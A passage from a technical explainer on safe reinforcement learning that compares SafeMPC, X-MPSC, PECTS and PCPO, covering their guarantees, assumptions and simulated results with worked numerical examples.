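$$s_{t+1}=f_0(s_t,a_t)+g(s_t,a_t).$$

For each state and action, the Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error lies within $\beta_n\sigma$ of the mean for all states and actions at once, where

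$$\beta_n=B_g+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Here $B_g$ is an upper limit on the complexity of $g$, as measured by the kernel, $\lambda$ describes the measurement noise, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ observations could provide about $g$. With illustrative values of $\lambda=0.1$, $\gamma_n=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta_n$ is about 3.0 if $B_g=1$ and about 4.0 if $B_g=2$. The designer has to supply $B_g$, because no finite amount of data can establish an upper limit on it.

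This covers a single prediction, but a plan needs several in a row. SafeMPC represents the states the system could be in at each step as an ellipsoid. To get the next ellipsoid, it moves the centre to the predicted next state, stretches the shape according to a linear approximation of the dynamics, and enlarges it by a margin of

$$\beta_n\sigma+\frac{L_1}{2}\,l^2+L_2\,l$$

in each component of the state, where $l$ is the distance from the centre of the current ellipsoid to its furthest point. The first term covers the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second covers the error from treating curved dynamics as straight, with $L_1$ limiting how quickly the slope of $f_0$ can change. The third allows $g$ to differ between the centre and the edge, with $L_2$ limiting how quickly $g$ can change.

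These margins compound. Suppose the rough model of a one-dimensional system is linear and leaves any deviation unchanged, $\beta_n\sigma$ is 2 cm, and $L_2$ is 0.2. The half-width of the region then grows by 20% plus 2 cm at each step. It reaches 15 cm after five steps, 52 cm after ten, and more than 9 m after 25, which makes it impossible to certify a plan as long as those in PETS.

SafeMPC slows this growth by adding a feedback correction to each planned action, proportional to the system's deviation from the centre of the ellipsoid. If the feedback removes 30% of any deviation at each step, the half-width in the example levels off at about 22 cm.

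A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states, every corrected action stays within the actuator limits, and the last ellipsoid fits inside the terminal set.

Koller and colleagues don't prove that such a plan exists at every step. The last ellipsoid fits in the terminal set, but it might grow past the set's edge when predicted one step further. SafeMPC handles this by storing its most recent acceptable plan. If the search finds no new plan, the controller executes the next action of the stored one. If it reaches the end of that plan, the backup controller takes over. A failed search therefore doesn't threaten safety, whereas a planner like RCE has to choose among unsafe candidates when its search fails.

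SafeMPC's resulting theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system violates no constraint at any point in its operation. With $\delta=0.01$, the probability of any violation is at most 1%, however long the system runs. Under a limit on the risk at each step, like RAZER's, the total risk can grow as the system runs.

The theorem requires all of the following:

- The dynamics don't change over time and contain no randomness, although measurements used for learning may be noisy.
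- The designer has a smooth rough model of the system.
- The error of that model fits the chosen kernel, and its complexity is below a known limit.
- The designer knows the limits $L_1$ and $L_2$ on how quickly the functions change.
- The permitted states and actions are known and form *polytopes*, which are convex shapes with flat sides.
- The designer has a backup controller and a polytope of states in which that controller keeps the system.
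- The system starts in that polytope.
- The controller observes the true state when it plans.

Koller and colleagues relax some of these requirements in a longer version of the work, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They allow the backup controller to let the system leave the terminal set, as long as the system stays within the permitted states. They also derive a second way to compute the ellipsoids, which replaces the limit on the unknown function $g$ with limits on functions the designer can inspect. They describe how to extend the theorem to noisy state measurements by starting the plan from an ellipsoid around the measured state.

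The example vehicle fails two of the requirements, because its wheels slip at random on gravel and the floor around a circular hazard isn't convex. A designer could fix the second problem by confining the vehicle to a corridor beside the hazard, but this would rule out every route on the other side. The random slipping is harder to fix. Koller and colleagues say they assume a deterministic system because it is difficult to design a backup controller and safe set for a random one.

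The 2018 experiments used a simulated pendulum that the controller had to keep from falling, with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The rough model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. The backup controller supplied 25 initial samples from inside the terminal set. SafeMPC then chose 300 more samples where its model was most uncertain, considering only those for which it had a plan that returned to the terminal set.

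With a one-step plan, the planner could barely leave the terminal set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. With five, early exploration was too cautious because every plan had to provably return to the terminal set, and the uncertainty at the end of the plan was often too large to fit inside it.

These experiments don't test the theorem. Koller and colleagues thought the theoretical $\beta_n$ might be too conservative and used a fixed value of 2 instead. They also measured how much information the samples provided, so the results are evidence more about exploration than about the probability of a fall.

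A four-step plan may be long enough to return to safety, but it is short for earning reward. SafeMPC can therefore plan two trajectories, a short one that returns to the terminal set and a longer one for the task. The two must share their first action, which the controller executes. In a second pendulum experiment, without resets, planning both trajectories improved exploration at every horizon except the one-step horizon.

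### Replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) replace the Gaussian process and the rough model with an ensemble of five probabilistic networks. Their method, X-MPSC, checks the actions of a separate learned policy and corrects them when necessary.

At each step, the policy proposes an action $a_t$. X-MPSC searches for a plan $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal:

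$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ \|a_t-v_0\|^2 .$$

Each network predicts its own *tube*, a sequence of ellipsoids around a predicted trajectory. All five tubes must stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set. Suppose the policy proposes 80% throttle. If four networks predict a safe return from any throttle up to 50%, but the fifth only up to 20%, X-MPSC applies 20%. A single pessimistic network can therefore restrict the whole system, and Gronauer and colleagues acknowledge that larger ensembles make the method safer but more conservative.

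X-MPSC needs data from a safe controller before learning begins. The controller can be poor at the task as long as it keeps the system within a small safe region. Gronauer and colleagues used simple stabilising controllers for three of their four tasks. For the fourth, a pendulum, they used random actions, because the motor was too weak for these to cause a violation. They collected 8,000 samples per task, which would take less than three minutes on a real system that acts 50 times per second. Some of the methods they compared with X-MPSC need examples of violations in their initial data.

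The argument for safety follows the same pattern as Koller and colleagues' proof. The system starts in a set where a backup controller is safe, every accepted plan ends in such a set, and the previous plan remains available if the search fails. Gronauer and colleagues present this as an intuition supported by experiments, and it rests on four assumptions:

- A safe backup policy exists.
- The initial states and the terminal set are convex and lie inside the set where that policy is safe.
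- The disturbances are bounded, and the dynamics don't change abruptly from one state to the next.
- The ensemble is accurate enough that the real trajectory always lies in at least one tube, or between tubes.

The last assumption takes the place of the Gaussian process theorem in SafeMPC, but nothing in the training of the networks ensures that it holds. Gronauer and colleagues call it very strong. The networks' predicted variances set the widths of the tubes, and the published formula has no multiplier like $\beta_n$ to enlarge them. At the first planned step, each tube therefore extends only one standard deviation from the predicted state. Even if the noise were Gaussian and the variances were exactly right, a plan whose tube touches a limit would break that limit 16% of the time. If the ensemble were overconfident, its variances would be too small and the plan would break the limit more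 often.

The implementation also estimates the terminal set from data, as the convex hull of all states from which the solver found an acceptable plan. This allows exploration to expand, but if network errors cause the solver to wrongly accept a plan from some state, that state enters the estimate and later plans may end there. X-MPSC uses an estimate from several training rounds earlier to limit this risk.

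Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC in simulation on a pendulum, a cartpole, a two-jointed arm and a drone with a 12-dimensional state, running each task five times. Even without a rough model, X-MPSC had significantly fewer violations than the model-free baselines in most cases, though one baseline matched it on the drone. X-MPSC's final reward was somewhat lower than that of a Lagrangian method, which had the highest reward among the baselines.

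Adding a rough physical model with parameters 20% off cut violations by about a factor of ten. They fell to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone. Cartpole remained difficult because it starts in an unstable position, so when the cart first leaves familiar states, the controller may not have learned how to recover. In a separate test of 54 settings on the pendulum, larger ensembles had fewer violations, while longer plans sped up learning but caused more violations.

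The search for an acceptable plan failed in 0% to 2% of steps, except on the two-jointed arm, where it failed in about 39% of steps in the worst run. In theory, a backup controller should take over when the stored plan runs out. The X-MPSC implementation instead turns the constraints into large penalties after $N$ failures in a row, so the safety argument no longer applies at that point.

The other obstacle is computation time. For a five-step plan with five networks of 20 units per layer, solving the problem on one processor core took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. A controller that acts 50 times per second has only 0.02 seconds for each action. A ten-step plan took 7.9 seconds, and networks with 100 units per layer took 26 seconds. PETS typically uses 500 units per layer. Gronauer and colleagues therefore kept the networks small and constrained at most two components of the state.

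X-MPSC also has a weakness common to filters that don't take the task into account. Koller and colleagues illustrate it with a system that moves one step at a time along the integers. The best position is −1, which is forbidden, and the second best is 1. From 0, a policy that ignores the constraint proposes moving to −1. The filter replaces this with the closest permitted action, which is to stay at 0, so the system stays there forever, although moving to 1 would be safe and better. A learner that trains on the corrected actions, as X-MPSC's does, may eventually change its proposal. SafeMPC avoids the problem by choosing the safe action and the task action together.

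### Barrier functions in place of a terminal set

A control barrier function (CBF) can remove the need for a terminal set. It assigns every state a number $h(s)$ that is non-negative on the safe set, and the controller limits how quickly that number may fall. For the braking vehicle, $h$ can be the distance left after an emergency stop, $x-v^2/2$. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so every safe state has an action that satisfies the limit, however short the plan is.

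PECTS, Kaypak and colleagues' version of PETS with safety checks, learns such a function with a neural network. It requires the expected value after each step to be at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the current value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{k+1})\big]\ \ge\ \kappa\,h(s_k).$$

The experiments used $\kappa=0.95$, so if a state has a barrier value of 0.9, the average value of the next state must be at least 0.855. Without randomness, the value could shrink toward zero but never become negative.

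Computing this expectation exactly would require many extra samples at every step of every plan. PECTS uses a simpler test that implies it. The barrier network has a limited slope, so its output can change by at most $L_h$ for each unit of change in the state. If network $e$ in the ensemble predicts a next state with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$, each particle assigned to it must satisfy

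$$\Gamma_e=h(\mu_e)-\kappa\,h(s)-L_h\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_e}\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the predicted variances. Suppose the current barrier value is 0.9, the value at the predicted mean is 0.88, and $L_h$ is 1. If the square root is 0.02, the margin is $0.88-0.855-0.02=0.005$ and the action passes. If it is 0.03, the margin is −0.005 and the action fails.

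### How much the barrier condition guarantees

Random disturbances can still push the barrier value below zero, even if it satisfies the condition on average. An earlier theorem by Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), which Kaypak and colleagues restate, limits the probability that this happens within $K$ steps. If the barrier value starts at $h_0$, has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ per step, and never falls more than $q$ below its expected value in one step, then

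$$P_{\text{exit}}\le T\!\left(\frac{\kappa^K h_0}{q},\ \frac{\sigma\sqrt{K}}{q}\right),\qquad T(\lambda,\xi)=\exp\!\Big[\lambda-(\lambda+\xi^2)\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\xi^2}\Big)\Big].$$

The barrier network's output always lies between −1 and 1, so $q=2$ is always valid. But it is very pessimistic, since a fall of 2 would take the system from the safest possible state to the least safe in one step.

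Kaypak and colleagues prove a version that allows a smaller cutoff and adds the probability that some step exceeds it. For Gaussian disturbances, the bound is

$$P_{\text{exit}}\le T\!\left(\frac{\kappa^K h_0}{q},\ \frac{\sigma\sqrt{S_K}}{q}\right)+K e^{-q^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $S_K$ equals $K$ if $\kappa=1$ and is smaller if $\kappa<1$. In this version, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise multiplied by limits on how strongly the dynamics and the barrier function respond to it.

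Take 10 steps, a starting value of 0.9, a deviation of 0.1 per step, and no expected decrease, so that $\kappa=1$. The earlier theorem with $q=2$ gives

$$T(0.45,\ 0.158)\approx0.39 .$$

With $q=0.4$, the new bound gives

$$T(2.25,\ 0.791)+10\,e^{-8}\approx0.118+0.003\approx0.12 .$$

The guaranteed limit on the risk falls from 39% to 12%, although the system is the same. Even 12% is loose, since the true risk would be below 0.5% if the barrier value followed a simple random walk with Gaussian steps of this size.

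Allowing an expected decrease weakens both results. With $\kappa=0.95$, as in the experiments, the bounds in this example rise to about 0.63 and 0.30, because the factor $\kappa^K$ shrinks the starting value to 60% over 10 steps, 28% over 25 and 8% over 50. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the factor is practically zero, so the bound is not useful for the whole episode.

These bounds also require the barrier condition to hold on the real system, while the planner checks it only on the learned model. Kaypak and colleagues work out how much the difference matters. Let $\varepsilon_\mu$ limit the error in the predicted mean, and let $\varepsilon_q$ limit how far the model underestimates the spread. The real system then satisfies

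$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{k+1})\big]\ \ge\ \kappa\,h(s_k)+\Gamma_e-L_h(\varepsilon_\mu+\varepsilon_q).$$

The condition is guaranteed to hold if the margin $\Gamma_e$ is at least as large as the last term. If both errors can reach 0.01, the action needs a margin of 0.02, so the one that passed with 0.005 isn't guaranteed to meet the condition. PECTS accepts any margin above zero because the size of the errors is unknown. Training encourages a larger margin on recorded states and actions, but an ensemble that underestimates its errors gives no warning when that margin is too small.

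The bounds also assume that every state the learned barrier function labels safe is safe, and that some available action satisfies the condition. Kaypak and colleagues found that PECTS sometimes had no acceptable plan early in training. This became rarer as training went on and didn't happen in the final evaluation. When PECTS enters its recovery mode, it stops enforcing the condition, so the bounds no longer apply.

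A designer can remove these gaps by supplying the missing knowledge. According to Kaypak and colleagues, *Probabilistically Safe and Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) takes this approach. Its method also uses a barrier function within MPC, but it assumes that the designer already knows both the system model and the barrier function, and it learns the controller's parameters. If the model and barrier function are correct, there is no prediction error to allow for and no risk that the controller has learned the wrong safe region. The method would suit the vehicle if its braking and the hazard's position were known. PECTS is for cases where they are unknown, so its guarantee is weaker.

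### What PECTS achieved in simulation

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS on three simulated robots: a unicycle controlled through its forward speed and turning rate, a car controlled through its speed and steering rate, and a double integrator controlled only through its acceleration. In separate tasks, each robot had to follow a circle between two walls and reach a goal among obstacles.

They trained five policies per method on each task and ran each policy on the same 200 episodes. One comparison method was PETS with a learned safety classifier, which subtracts 1,000 from the reward for states predicted to be unsafe. Another was PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that adjusts its penalty during training. Each table cell gives the average reward on the circle task or the success rate on the goal task, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

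| Task | PECTS | PETS with classifier | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 1,195 / 100% | 1,275 / 100% | 1,234 / 97.9% |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9% / 100% | 90.8% / 100% | 89.8% / 94.5% |
| Car, circle | 1,154 / 100% | 1,239 / 89.5% | 1,262 / 94% |
| Car, goal | 98.0% / 100% | 77.4% / 100% | 3.4% / 84.8% |
| Double integrator, circle | 1,107 / 100% | 1,149 / 100% | 1,270 / 100% |
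| Double integrator, goal | 100% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 86.4% |

PECTS was the only method with no violations on any task. It trained for 500 episodes, compared with 5,000 for the model-free methods. Two further model-free methods, CPO and CUP, did worse overall. CPO was safe in at least 94.7% of episodes but earned little reward on the circle tasks, and CUP was safe in only 77% to 91% of episodes.

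The classifier version of PETS is the most informative comparison because, like PECTS, it plans with a learned ensemble. Its learned classifier and large penalty were enough to avoid violations on five of the six tasks, and on two of those it earned more reward than PECTS. The barrier function made a clear difference to safety only for the car on the circle. On the goal tasks, PECTS's main advantage was reaching the goal more often.

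If the episodes were independent, a thousand without a violation would put the true violation rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the episodes came from only five trained policies per task. The table also excludes the 500 training episodes.

Kaypak and colleagues calculated both bounds along one episode in which the car followed the circle. The earlier theorem's bound was close to 1 throughout. The new bound was close to 0 when it covered the next 25 steps, but when it covered 40 or 50, it rose whenever the car came near a wall. Each step lasted 0.02 seconds, so the useful guarantee covered half a second. The calculation also used the true distribution of the disturbances, which a designer wouldn't know for a real robot, and the simulated noise was small, typically moving the car 0.6 mm per step along each axis.

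These tests hardly involved momentum, which is the reason for needing a guarantee beyond the end of the plan. The unicycle and the car set their speed directly, so they can stop at once. Only the double integrator has to brake, and from its top speed of 1.5 m/s it needs 0.5 seconds to stop at 3 m/s², exactly the length of its 25-step plan.

For the double integrator, the designers of PECTS built knowledge of braking into the labels from which the barrier function learns. The program that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe enlarges the robot's collision area in proportion to the square of its speed toward an obstacle, which is also how stopping distance grows. Kaypak and colleagues list this reliance on complex safety sensors as a limitation for robots with momentum, and they haven't yet tested PECTS on a real robot.

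## What does PCPO do, and what does it guarantee?

PCPO changes the policy's parameters between rounds of driving to keep the average cost within a limit. Unlike SafeMPC, X-MPSC and PECTS, it has no plan to check before the robot acts. Its theorems guarantee much less than SafeMPC's.

### One update in two steps

In each round, the vehicle first drives under the current policy. PCPO uses the recorded trajectories to estimate the average cost and the *advantage* of each action. An action's cost advantage is the extra expected future cost of taking that action now and then returning to the current policy. If the expected number of future hazard steps from some position is normally 2, and steering right raises it to 5, steering right has a cost advantage of 3 there. The reward advantage is the same quantity for reward.

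The first step ignores cost and looks for the policy with the highest average reward advantage inside a *trust region*, the set of policies similar enough to the current one that the recorded data are still useful for evaluating them. PCPO measures similarity by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The average divergence over the visited states must not exceed a step size $\delta$. TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an unconstrained algorithm, uses only this step.

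Yang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001 in their experiments. If the policy picks steering angles from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10°, this value lets the mean angle shift by about 0.14° per update.

The second step, the projection, moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, and changes nothing if the first step already produced such a policy.

A neural network has too many parameters for PCPO to solve either step exactly. It therefore treats reward and cost as linear in the parameters $\theta$, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

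$$\theta_{k+\frac12}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta,$$

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{k+\frac12})^{\top}L\,(\theta-\theta_{k+\frac12})\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)+b\le 0 .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward and $a$ is the gradient of the cost (a vector, not an action). $b$ is the current cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly changes in the parameters alter the policy's choice of actions. The matrix $L$ equals $H$ if the projection uses KL divergence, and the identity matrix if it uses straight-line ($L^2$) distance between parameters.

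Both problems have exact solutions, which combine into one formula:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,H^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\eta\,a^{\top}H^{-1}g+b}{a^{\top}L^{-1}a}\right)L^{-1}a,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}} .$$

For example, suppose a policy with two parameters starts at $(0,0)$, with $H$ the identity, $g=(1,0)$, $a=(1,1)$, $b=-0.5$ and $\delta=0.5$. Then $\eta=1$, and the first step reaches $(1,0)$. This raises the predicted cost by 1, but $b=-0.5$ allows a rise of only 0.5, so the predicted cost is 0.5 over the limit. Dividing this excess by $a^{\top}a=2$ gives 0.25, and the projection subtracts $0.25\times(1,1)$. The update ends at $(0.75,-0.25)$, where the predicted cost has risen by exactly 0.5.

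The real cost may not be linear. If it also included 0.2 times the square of the first parameter, this policy would exceed the limit by about 0.11. A step one tenth as long would make that error a hundred times smaller, which is why PCPO relies on small steps.

The published projection problem also omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that appears in the paper's proof. With a discount of 0.99 the factor is 100, so implementing the printed version literally would let a policy that is 0.5 below its cost limit raise its predicted cost by 50. The formulas above assume that $a$ includes the factor.

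Even the approximate version takes a lot of computation. The policy network for the simplest robot in the 2020 experiments has about 2,800 weights, so $H$ would have nearly 8 million entries. PCPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate products such as $H^{-1}g$ iteratively, without inverting $H$.

### Which distance to project with

The two projections agree in the example because $H$ is the identity. Suppose instead that the second parameter affects behaviour more strongly than the first, so that $H$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The $L^2$ projection still ends at $(0.75,-0.25)$, but the KL projection ends at $(0.6,-0.1)$. The KL projection moves the sensitive parameter less, so it corrects the cost with a smaller change in behaviour.

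The two projections can also lead to different final policies. With the KL projection, PCPO stops at the limit only when the reward and cost gradients point the same way, so that no small change could raise the reward without raising the cost. With the $L^2$ projection, it can stop even when such a change exists. For example, with the same $H$, $a=(1,1)$, $g=(1,4)$ and a policy exactly at the limit, the first step moves along $(1,1)$ and the $L^2$ projection moves the policy straight back to where it started. A small move along $(-1,1)$ would raise the predicted reward without raising the predicted cost, and the KL projection would make that move.

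In the experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the $L^2$ version satisfied the constraint better, while the KL version improved reward more steadily. They suggest that the KL projection can move the policy in a bad direction when the estimate of $H$ is poor, which is more likely when the policy has many parameters.

### CPO and Lagrangian methods

PCPO's predecessor, CPO, finds each policy update by solving a single optimization problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the update as the policy with the highest predicted reward among those inside the trust region and within the cost limit.

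In the two-parameter example, CPO would end at about $(0.91,-0.41)$, with the same predicted cost as PCPO but a predicted reward of 0.91 instead of 0.75. In general, when the current policy is safe, PCPO with the KL projection ends inside both sets, and CPO picks the best point that lies in both. Under the same approximations and step size, a single PCPO update from a safe policy therefore cannot have a higher predicted reward than CPO's. Any advantage of PCPO must come from elsewhere, most obviously from how it recovers from a violation.

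Suppose the current policy is 2 over the limit, so $b=2$. The nearest point with an acceptable predicted cost is $(-1,-1)$, at a distance of 1.41, but the trust region has radius 1. CPO's problem therefore has no solution, though in this example it would have one if $b$ were at most 1.41. CPO instead takes a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows. The step ends at $(-0.71,-0.71)$, still 0.59 over the limit.

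PCPO applies its usual formula to the same case and ends at $(-0.5,-1.5)$. The predicted cost is exactly at the limit, and the predicted reward falls by 0.5 instead of 0.71. But this point is 1.58 from the start, well outside the trust region, where the linear prediction of cost is less reliable. PCPO's approximate problem always has a solution, but that solution may not restore safety.

Lagrangian methods take a different approach and adjust a penalty during training. The version that Yang and colleagues compared with PCPO changes the penalty weight $\lambda$ after every round:

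$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

where $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the policy's expected cost and $d$ is the limit. The weight reacts late. Suppose the limit is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the vehicle averages 3 hazard steps per episode until the weight reaches 2. Starting from zero, that takes ten rounds. If the weight overshoots to 3 and the cost drops to 0.5, the weight needs another 20 rounds to come back down, and the vehicle is too cautious in the meantime.

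PCPO needs no such weight, which Yang and colleagues present as freedom from tuning, but a user still has to choose $\delta$ and the type of projection. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) object in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* that a Lagrangian method may have to run unsafe policies before reaching a safe one. The same is true of PCPO, since its updates can also overshoot.

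### What the theorems allow

For a policy that currently satisfies the constraint, Yang and colleagues prove that one update with the KL projection gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage relative to the old policy. Achiam and colleagues had already proved the same bound for CPO.

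With $\delta=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowed excess is

$$\frac{0.01414\times0.99}{0.0001}\,\epsilon_C\approx140\,\epsilon_C .$$

If the new policy adds an expected 0.1 hazard steps in its worst state ($\epsilon_C = 0.1$), the bound allows a cost of 15 against a limit of 1. A vehicle that stays in the hazard forever has a discounted cost of 100, the maximum, so every policy satisfies the bound once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.7. For the bound to exceed the limit by less than 1, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below about 0.007.

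The bound is loose mostly because of the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$ the multiplier would be about 1.3, but the policy would then give almost no weight to anything more than a few dozen steps ahead. Smaller steps also help, but $\delta$ must be 10,000 times smaller to make the multiplier 100 times smaller.

The bound is not as loose as the multiplier alone would make it, because $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks with the update and is zero if the policy doesn't change. But the trust region limits only the average change in the policy over the states the vehicle visits. That average can be small even if the policy changes a lot in a corner the vehicle rarely enters, while $\epsilon_C$, which PCPO never calculates, depends on the worst state anywhere.

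The bound is looser for a policy that already violates the constraint, because $\delta+b^2/(2a^{\top}H^{-1}a)$ replaces $\delta$. In the recovery example, this replaces 0.5 with 1.5, so the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.7. Under the theorems, reward can also fall, by up to the same multiplier times the corresponding reward term.

Achiam and colleagues derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit, given a safe starting policy and exact estimates. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, and the margin grows with the distance from the current policy. They didn't use this update because at discount factors close to 1 the margin grows so quickly that the policy would hardly change. CPO takes larger steps, some of which may break the limit, and PCPO does the same.

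The proof also assumes a convex set of acceptable policies and exact solutions to both steps, whereas the program people run uses linear and quadratic approximations, with gradients estimated from a finite number of trajectories. Yang, Ji and colleagues criticise both CPO and PCPO for having no theory of how much error these approximations add. "Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" says at one point that the projection ensures constraint satisfaction throughout learning, but its theorems don't support this.

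### The 2020 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four simulated tasks, with five runs of each:

- In Gather, a robot collects green apples and may pick up only a limited number of red fruit.
- In Circle, a robot earns reward for moving along a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region.
- In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and must not keep a light red for more than 7 seconds in a row.
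- In Bottleneck, it steers a group of autonomous cars through a merge without forcing human drivers to go slowly for more than 10 seconds.

The PCPO experiments used both a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant" in Gather and Circle. The last two constraints concern fairness to other road users, not physical safety.

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization reports that PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods across the tasks, and about 15% more reward. The gap was largest for the point robot, where PCPO had 66 times fewer violations than CPO on Circle and 15 times fewer on Gather at the same reward. PCPO was the only algorithm that learned an acceptable policy on every task, although it exceeded the limit slightly more on the two traffic tasks. The Lagrangian method's constraint values fluctuated, especially on Circle, and it gave up more reward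 than necessary. A fixed penalty came close to satisfying the constraint, but only after considerable tuning of its weight.

These were good results for 2020. PCPO violated constraints less than CPO, which may be because it recovers better, but the experiments don't separate the effect of recovery from the effects of other differences between the two methods.

### How PCPO compares now

Later comparisons are much less favourable to PCPO. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) introduced CUP (constrained update projection), which also improves the reward first and then projects, but replaces PCPO's linear and quadratic approximations with ordinary gradient steps on the original functions. In their tests, with ten runs on each of five tasks, PCPO ended above the cost limit on four tasks, though by less than 2% on one. On Swimmer, its cost was 74 against a limit of 24.5. On the remaining task, Hopper,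 PCPO was well within the limit but earned a reward of only 215, compared with 2,026 for CUP.

The most recent comparison comes from *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026). CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization) is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy exceeds the limit. The correction is based on the shortest step back to the predicted limit, which has the same geometry as PCPO's $L^2$ projection. The length of that step is the violation divided by the steepness of the cost. CSPO aims for only a fraction of that step and adds the correction to the training objective rather than jumping to the limit, so a poor gradient estimate does less harm.

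Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows reward, then cost, near the end of training for four of the tasks. The cost limit was 25. In the first three tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach goals without entering hazards.

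| Task | CSPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 1,729 / 18.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 4,706 / 14.7 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,113 / 22.5 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 19.8 / 27.1 |

PCPO stayed within the limit on three of these tasks, compared with two for CPO, but earned less reward than CPO on all four. Caution doesn't explain the gap, since the two had almost the same cost on Ant and CPO earned 77% more reward there. On PointGoal, the task most like the vehicle's, PCPO had both the lowest reward and the highest cost of the four methods. The Hopper scores are less certain because PCPO's score has a margin of error of about 520 points.

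The result may depend partly on settings. PCPO ran with $\delta=0.01$, a hundred times the value used in 2020, which makes each policy update about ten times larger and raises the multiplier in the bound from 140 to 1,400. Larger updates also make the linear prediction of cost less accurate. Keeping the old value might not have helped, since training had only 500 rounds (10 million steps at 20,000 per round). CSPO used one correction strength for the movement tasks and another for navigation.

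PCPO and CUP each did best in the paper that introduced them, and CSPO did best or nearly so in its own, which is a reason to read these papers' comparisons carefully. CUP met all five cost limits in 2022 but exceeded the limit on Ant in the 2026 comparison. PCPO's cost on Ant was 70% above the limit in 2022 and 26% below it in 2026, although the limits and training settings differed. In both later papers, PCPO earned far less reward than the best method in most of the tasks where it met the limit. It is now a standard baseline, but a designer who wanted a strong model-free method in 2026 would have little reason to start with it.

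Belouadah and colleagues measured how many rounds each method took to get back within the limit after a violation. PCPO ought to do well on this measure, but their published recovery figures cover CSPO and five other methods and omit both PCPO and CPO, so how quickly PCPO recovers remains an open question.

### What PCPO lacks for safe exploration

PCPO has to run a policy to measure how many steps the vehicle spends in the hazard, so it can't correct a bad update until the vehicle has driven under the new policy for a whole round. A round of 20,000 steps contains 100 episodes of 200 steps each. If an update raises the average from 1 hazard step per episode to 5, the vehicle spends 500 steps in the hazard before PCPO can correct the policy.

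PCPO's limit on expected cost also can't distinguish frequent small violations from rare long ones. Discounting is another weakness because it gives later violations less weight. At a discount of 0.99, a hazard step at the end of a 200-step episode counts about 13% as much as one at the start. A policy can therefore lower its measured cost by entering the hazard later, without entering it less often.

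Finally, PCPO cannot check an action before the vehicle takes it. The policies in the 2020 experiments draw each action from a Gaussian. Suppose the vehicle is passing the hazard on its right, and the policy's steering angle has a mean of 10° to the left and a standard deviation of 5°. About 2.3% of the sampled angles then point toward the hazard. A filter like X-MPSC predicts where each action leads, so it could replace those actions. PCPO executes them, and their constraint cost affects only the next policy update.

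## What changes when a policy is trained inside the learned model?

PCPO can respond to a hazard only after the vehicle has driven into it. With a learned dynamics model, the vehicle can have most of its accidents in simulation instead. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Drive with the current policy and record what happens.
2. Retrain the ensemble on all the recorded data.
3. Simulate many trajectories in which the policy picks the actions and the ensemble predicts the results.
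4. Use the simulated rewards and costs to update the policy under the constraint, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times before driving again.

The product is an ordinary policy, so the vehicle needs no search at each step.

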